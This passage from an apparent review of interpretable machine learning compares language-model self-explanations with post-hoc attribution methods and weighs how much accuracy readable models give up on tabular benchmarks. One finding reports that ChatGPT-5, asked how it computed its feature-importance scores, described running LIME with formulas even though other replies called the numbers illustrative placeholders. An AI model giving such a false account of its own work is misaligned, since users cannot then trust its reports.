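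The advantage is small, however. The borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, although they came from models whose only connection to the tested model was giving the same answer. The predictors probably benefited mostly from reasoning that many language models share, such as the idea that older patients are more likely to have heart disease.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that external explanation methods cannot replicate this self-knowledge. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because another model's written account is only one kind of post-hoc explanation. LIME and SHAP run the tested model on many altered inputs, and the outside models did not. A method that used data on how the model responds when a patient's age changes might predict its next answer better than either the model's own written account or another model's.

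### Self-explanations against feature attribution

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) found that post-hoc methods that query the model did much better than self-explanations. The task was to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B) did this on ten datasets. They also scored the importance of each field or word and proposed a change to the records that would reverse the answer. Three post-hoc methods produced the same kinds of explanation by altering the records and querying the model again.

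Teofili and colleagues tested the importance scores by removing more and more of the highest-ranked features and measuring how well the models still matched records. A smaller area under the resulting curve means that the highest-ranked features were the ones that mattered.

| Measure | Self-explanations | Post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Area after removing top features (lower is better) | 0.13–0.32 | below 0.1 |
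| Proposed changes to fields that reversed the answer | 63–81% | 82–100% |

The comparison somewhat favours the post-hoc methods, because they find explanations in much the same way as the tests judge them. CERTA, which scored 100%, copies values from other records until the model's answer changes, so it has already checked its proposal, whereas the language model has to propose a change without trying it. The post-hoc methods still have a real advantage, because a user who wants to know what would reverse a decision is better off with a checked answer.

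The self-explanations also depended on the prompt, with three prompts producing noticeably different rankings of the same features. When asked how it had calculated its scores, ChatGPT-5 most often described running LIME, with formulas, although in some replies it said that the numbers were illustrative placeholders. Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. Llama described a different method from one record to the next.

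A loan study also found mismatches, but they are harder to interpret. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three small language models to estimate whether borrowers would repay, and used SHAP to measure how each feature affected the estimates. The models' explanations often failed to match the SHAP values. One prompt gave the model only a feature's name and asked whether its effect would be positive, negative or neutral. The answer is a general claim about lending, which need not match how the feature affected the estimate for a particular application. The SHAP values were also estimated from only four random orderings of the features, so a mismatch does not show which explanation was wrong.

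The study also shows why people want self-explanations to work. A language model gives a self-explanation along with its answer, while even this reduced version of SHAP needed about 440 calls to the model for each loan, or 110,000 for the 250 loans in the sample.

For text, the results conflict. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found that attribution methods identified the words behind a prediction more faithfully than the model's own explanations did. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) found the opposite when only a few words were masked. The study asked four open-weight models to classify film reviews and news articles about forced labour, and to pick out the words that supported each answer. Masking the first 5% to 10% of words lowered a model's preference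 for its answer most when those words came from its own explanation. Masking words chosen by two methods based on gradients or on tracing relevance back through the network had less effect.

The models had not ranked the words in their self-explanations, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them with a post-hoc search that repeatedly found the words whose removal lowered the preference most. Masking the same words in random order had a much weaker effect. The attribution methods had to use their own rankings, which often gave high scores to formatting markers, such as the one that opens a text. A model may depend on such a marker, but a reader learns little from seeing it highlighted.

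Teofili and colleagues combine self-generated and post-hoc explanations in a method called ELLMER. The language model explains its answer in response to three different prompts, and ELLMER keeps the features that appear most often among the top scores. A post-hoc method then tests only those features. The resulting explanations were almost as good as those from a full search and took far fewer tokens to produce. However, if the model never mentions an important feature, the search may not test it.

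*From Plausible to Actionable* suggests the reverse arrangement, in which a post-hoc method finds the evidence and a language model explains it in plain words. This could help people who cannot read a table of scores, but the model may leave out evidence or invent a causal claim. The paper therefore recommends checking the model's explanation against the post-hoc method's result.

### What ties each explanation to the prediction

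The table lists the main kinds of explanation, with examples of the evidence for each. The measurements come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Link to the prediction | Guarantee | Measured result | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is the model, as in a decision set | A rule that fires alone determines the prediction | Defaults or tie-breaks decided 14–22% of cases in 2016 | Conflicts and default labels |
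| The model predicts only from the explanation, as with selectors and concepts | The predictor receives nothing else directly | A separate evaluator identified 11% of digits from L2X's selections and 87% from REAL-X's | Label encoding and concept leakage |
| Contributions add up to the prediction, as in B-cos networks | The sum is exact | 0.96 for finding the right atoms, against 0.83 for the better post-hoc method | Weights that depend on the whole input |
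| The explanation is another output, as with written reasons | None | Gains of 11–37% in predicting answers, with 6–15% of explanations misleading every predictor | Omitted influences and invented reasons |
| A simple model imitates the black box, as in BETA | None for a new case | About 80–85% agreement with a neural network | Different labels, or the same label for different reasons |
| A post-hoc method tests altered inputs, as in CERTA | Only what the tested inputs show | Area below 0.1, against 0.13–0.32 for self-explanations | Unnatural inputs and too few tests |
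| A solver proves that some features fix the prediction | True for every possible input | A fraction of a second per case for decision lists and trees | Models too large for the solver |

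## What self-explanation costs in accuracy

A clinic that replaces a neural network with readable rules can check the reasons for a diagnosis, but more of its diagnoses may be wrong. The loss in accuracy is the gap in performance between a model required to explain itself and the best model without that requirement. The measured loss depends on which model is used for comparison, how carefully researchers tune each model, and how long the explanation may be.

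### How to measure the cost

Rudin doubts that anyone would think it fair to compare a 1984 decision tree algorithm with a 2018 deep learning model and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. The opposite mistake is to compare a new interpretable model with a weak black-box model. For example, GraphRules often did at least as well as a random forest, but random forests are now far from the best models for tabular data.

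Both models also need the same data and equal tuning. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built the *TabArena* benchmark with these aims. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. Most models get one default configuration and 200 random ones, each with up to an hour per training set. Cross-validation within the training data picks the best configuration. The benchmark accepts new models, which keeps its comparisons current.

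Most readable models come in several sizes, so a single accuracy figure is not enough. For the ten invented patients, a model with no conditions predicts asthma for everyone and is right about six. With one condition, "if allergy, then asthma, otherwise lung cancer", it is right about nine. With two, "if 50 or older and no allergy, then lung cancer, otherwise asthma", it is right about all ten. The loss of accuracy on these patients is therefore 40, 10 or 0 percentage points, depending on how long a model the reader accepts.

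Rudin describes a common way to set the length, which is to minimize

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model.

If λ is 0.01, the model gains another condition only when doing so lowers the error by at least one percentage point. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, making it more complex in steps, and measuring how much each step improves performance.

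### Why a narrower class can still predict better

Let *F* be all the classifiers that a learner could choose, and let *S* be the readable ones among them. The best classifier in *F* fits the training data at least as well as the best one in *S*, because everything in *S* is also in *F*:

lowest training error in *F* ≤ lowest training error in *S*.

On new data, a model restricted to simple rules can be more accurate than a more flexible one. Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have a disease, and that nothing else in their records helps to predict it. The rule "if the patient smokes, then ill, otherwise healthy" is right about 80% of the time. A more flexible model could get 100% of the training cases right by memorizing them. For a new smoker, it might copy the label of the most similar smoker in the training data. That label is right if both smokers are ill (0.8 × 0.8) or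 both are healthy (0.2 × 0.2), which happens only 68% of the time. With more data or a penalty on complexity, the flexible model could also reach 80%, so the restriction helps most when data are scarce and noisy.

When a readable model does predict worse, the loss can have several causes:

- **Limited form.** Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. In *XNNTab* (2025), its F1 score was close to that of boosted trees on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716) and far below it on another (0.358 against 0.974). A single decision tree scored 0.932 on the second dataset, so a different readable form recovered most of the loss.
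- **Brevity.** The 2016 decision set for the patient data became more accurate without the terms that favoured few, short rules.
- **Discarded input.** FRESH did worse than a full-text classifier on film sentences when it kept only a fifth of each one.
- **Incomplete concepts.** A model that lacks a concept it needs may be unable to predict well without leakage.
- **Harder optimization.** The learner may simply fail to find the best readable model.

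The last of these is not inherent to explanation, because a better search can remove it. Rudin points out that constraints such as brevity make the search harder, but that good algorithms can often cope. CORELS, which finds provably optimal rule lists, needed less than a minute for a dataset of defendants from Florida. Interpretability may then require more computing time instead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

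Researchers can separate the causes of an accuracy gap by relaxing one restriction at a time. For example, if a proof shows that a rule list is the best of its length, any remaining gap must come from the length limit, the form of the rules or the features they use.

### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She writes that when data are structured and have meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance after preprocessing between complex classifiers, such as boosted trees, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression or decision lists. In her example, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.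 Other researchers still describe a trade-off as the general tendency, for example in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025).

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer an explanation for cases without a gap. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman used it for datasets that many different models describe about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* in a class *F* for which

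training error of *f* ≤ lowest training error in *F* + θ.

The user chooses the tolerance θ. If θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in *F* that belong to the set.

The ten patients have three yes-or-no features, which allow eight kinds of patient and 2⁸ = 256 possible classifiers. Two of these make no errors, because none of the ten is a non-smoker under 50 without an allergy and a classifier can give that kind either label. If the tolerance θ is 0.1, which allows one error, the set grows to 12 classifiers and the ratio is 12/256, or about 5%. One of the 12 is the rule with the single condition "allergy", and no rule that short would qualify if θ were zero.

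Classes such as neural networks are too large to count in this way, so the general argument assumes that the good complex models include everything within a certain distance of some central model, and that every region of that size contains at least one simple model. If so, at least one good model must be simple. Semenova and colleagues suggest a quick check before searching for it, which is to run several standard methods on the dataset. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

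### How noise helps simple models

Noise here means randomness in the labels, for example because nobody can know whether a released prisoner will find a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how it can lead to simpler models:

1. Noisy labels make a model's loss more variable.
2. The greater variability widens the gap between training and test performance.
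3. An analyst notices the gap in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models, which does better on new data.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, so an even simpler model may be among them.

On four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees as the researchers added noise. They observed the fourth step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

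Noise also shrinks the measured gap between two models directly. If each label flips with probability ρ, independently of everything else, a model with error *e* on the original labels has an expected error of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × *e*.

Two models with 90% and 85% accuracy score 74% and 71% when a fifth of the test labels flip, so the gap falls from five points to three. If the flips are clerical errors, the better model is still five points better at predicting the patients' true conditions, and the noisy test understates how much accuracy is lost by choosing the other model. If the outcome itself is random, three points is the real difference in accuracy.

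*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states two conditions for the argument: enough noise to produce many good models, and a simple model class that can represent the complex one well enough. Logistic regression fails the second condition on the dataset where it scored 0.358. Even when both conditions hold, a mathematically simple model, such as a lower-degree polynomial, may not be readable.

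The tolerance also allows lower accuracy. A simple model in a Rashomon set with θ = 0.01 may be a full percentage point less accurate on the training data than the best model in the chosen class. If researchers add a new, more accurate kind of model to that class, models that used to qualify for the set may drop out.

The noise argument does not apply when simple rules are used to imitate a black box. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that approximating an already chosen model generally does involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The black box's outputs are not noisy in the way that real outcomes are, so the rules have to reproduce every detail of its behaviour, including details that do not help predict the outcome. Rules that agree with a network on only 85% of patients may therefore lose much less than 15 percentage points of accuracy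 on the true diagnoses.

### Does "no gap" survive newer models?

Older comparisons found that interpretable models were modestly less accurate than complex ones. *General Pitfalls* cites work by Hand showing that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which decision trees and lists had a "limited predictive penalty" compared with ensembles. Neither result means that no accuracy was lost, and the models they were compared with have changed since.

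The strongest models for tables are now usually pretrained. A neural network trains on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones, and learns how to predict from labelled examples. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the others without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the TabArena leaderboard for the end of October 2026, which ranks 99 entries on the 51 datasets. The highest-ranked interpretable entry is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that uses boosted trees to draw a graph for each feature and for some pairs of features.

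| Model | Rating, default settings | Rating, tuned and combined | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 861 | 988 | 33.8% |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,184 | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | – | 7.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | – | 4.4% |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a difference of *d* points predicts that the higher-rated model wins on a share

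1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of datasets. Tuned LightGBM should therefore beat tuned EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. With default settings, EBM and LightGBM were level, so a comparison without tuning would have found no gap.

A model can win on almost every dataset by a tiny margin. Elo does not measure that margin, but improvability does. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) defines improvability as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's, averaged over the tests. The last column gives this figure for the best version of each model. For EBM it is 20.6%, so if EBM's error on a task were 10%, the best method's would typically be about 8%. LightGBM's figure is only 3.5 points lower. EBM is therefore only slightly less accurate than boosted trees by this measure, but both are well behind the pretrained models.

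These scores may slightly overstate how well EBM performs as a readable model. A doctor would want to read one set of graphs, but TabArena by default averages eight copies of a model like EBM, each trained on a different part of the data, and the tuned entry also combines several configurations.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports ordinary accuracy, which is easier to interpret. It tests classifiers on four collections of datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows per dataset. The table shows average accuracy, with the number of datasets in brackets.

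| Model | CC-18 (69) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TICL³ | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

EBM was within two points of CatBoost on every collection and marginally ahead on one. So the claim of little or no gap holds up fairly well for additive models against boosted trees, but not for logistic regression, which trailed CatBoost by 4.4 to 8.5 points. EBM trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. The limit on training rows probably helped TabICLv2, since Erickson and colleagues found that pretrained models do especially well on small datasets.

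The loss of accuracy was larger for predicting numbers than for predicting classes. On 119 datasets, EBM's average error was 0.601 times the standard deviation of the target values, compared with 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.479 for TabICLv2.

These benchmarks do not fully test Rudin's claim, because they use fixed datasets, and she argues that an interpretable model helps people improve the data between rounds of modelling. They also provide little evidence about short rule sets. Each of EBM's graphs can be read on its own, but a model with dozens of them is much longer than a decision set with 12 rules.

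A pretrained model is not always the most accurate black box. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the pretrained TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost's boosted trees on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) but lost to them on two sets of intensive care records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). Measuring how much accuracy a particular hospital would lose by using a self-explaining model therefore requires testing several black boxes on that hospital's own data.

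### Borrowing accuracy from a black box

Eisenberg and colleagues' TICL³ comes within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2 and still predicts with a weighted sum of features. It first fits one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, it then uses TabICLv2's internal representation to find the 400 most similar training cases, and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. The sum of the two models gives the class scores and each feature's contribution.

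Most of the extra accuracy comes from the case-by-case correction. On ten datasets, the shared linear model was right 76.1% of the time, and the correction raised this to 89.9%. But the black box determines which cases count as similar, and the contributions do not show how. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a weight of zero may still have affected the prediction by changing which cases the model retrieved.

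A faster version prepares local linear models in advance and blends them according to the new case's representation. It was almost as accurate as the main version, but in 43.8% of the real cases tested, every feature had a weight of zero for the predicted class. In those cases, the prediction came entirely from the choice of local models and their constants, and the explanation was empty.

In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) change only the last step of a pretrained model, so that each prediction is a weighted average of training labels. A reader can see how much each training example counted, but a black box still determines the similarities behind those weights. They report performance on par with existing pretrained models on 55 datasets. Eisenberg and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with the same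 method, which reached 82.6% at best on CC-18, compared with 87.2% for TabICLv2.

### Images and text

The Rashomon argument's assumption about simple models fails for raw photographs. A cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, so no short rule about particular pixels can identify it. Ji and colleagues note that decision trees work well when someone has already defined the features, but can't be part of the gradient-based training that a network uses to learn its own. Most self-explaining image models therefore still use a black box to extract features and restrict only the steps after that.

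The labels are often less noisy too, since people usually agree on whether a photograph shows a cat. But low noise does not guarantee a gap. *Amazing Things* points out that MNIST's handwritten digits are not noisy, yet almost any kind of method classifies them well.

On images, the measured loss of accuracy varies with the task. Concept models matched an ordinary network on knee X-rays but not on birds, and most of the first B-cos networks lost a little accuracy on ImageNet. These comparisons used ordinary networks of a similar design, so they measure the loss from the restriction itself, and the gap to the best current image model may be larger. The loss from selecting text also varies, with FRESH losing much less accuracy on whole film reviews than on single sentences.

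### Written reasons

Language models often answer more accurately when they write out steps first, but training them to give faithful explanations may make them less accurate. Comparing a model that answers at once with one that explains first measures the two effects combined.

The fair comparison for a self-explaining model is the same model with the same amount of reasoning and no training to explain itself. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it answers directly, 80% when it reasons first, and 77% after training to make its reasoning faithful. The faithfulness requirement lowers accuracy by three points, because the model could also reason first without it. Explanation seems to add seven points only when compared with direct answers.

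If a model answers before it explains, the explanation can't affect that answer, so any loss of accuracy must come from training. This loss can be large. The model that Doi and colleagues trained to name influential words in news articles lost more than 20 points of accuracy. A pipeline that predicts from the written reason alone has another source of error, because the reason may leave out part of the question.

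### When a small loss is worth accepting

The courts provide an example in which a readable model seems to cost nothing. COMPAS, the commercial risk program, uses more than 130 factors. From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS learned a list of three rules that predict whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, then arrest.
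2. Else if aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then arrest.
3. Else if more than three prior offences, then arrest.

Everyone else gets the prediction "no arrest". Rudin reports that the two models had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the county's data.

This comparison is limited because courts use COMPAS, while CORELS has been tested only on past records. It is also a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin writes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. The three rules therefore show that courts can get this level of accuracy without a secret model. Rudin's broader evidence is that standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones are about equally accurate at predicting new arrests.

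The shorter model has practical advantages that an accuracy score doesn't measure. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of at least one mistake, while a form with three entries has about a 3% chance. A judge can also see that the rules leave out the seriousness of the current charge, and can then consider it separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

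When a readable model is less accurate than a black box, its advantages have to outweigh the additional errors. If its accuracy is two percentage points lower, it makes 200 more wrong predictions per 10,000 patients. Assuming all mistakes are equally serious, the readable model makes up for this if its users catch at least 200 more mistakes than they would with the black box. Benchmarks cannot show whether this happens, because they test models without their users. If nobody will read the explanation before acting, it cannot help anyone catch mistakes, and the more accurate model is better unless the explanation has another use, such as supporting an appeal.

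A black box may also lose part of its accuracy lead in use. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine. Such a clue raises the score on test images from the same hospitals but may fail elsewhere. Clues like this don't always explain the lead, though. TabICLv2 still led EBM by 1.4 points on BeyondArena, which includes test cases from later periods and from groups absent from the training data.

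Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban deploying a black box when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. The weaker one would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The effect of the stricter rule depends on what counts as "the same" performance. If any measurable lead justified a black box, the leading pretrained models would qualify on nearly every tabular dataset. If regulators tolerated a loss of two points, EBM would be close enough to TabICLv2 on average in two of the four collections that Eisenberg and colleagues tested.
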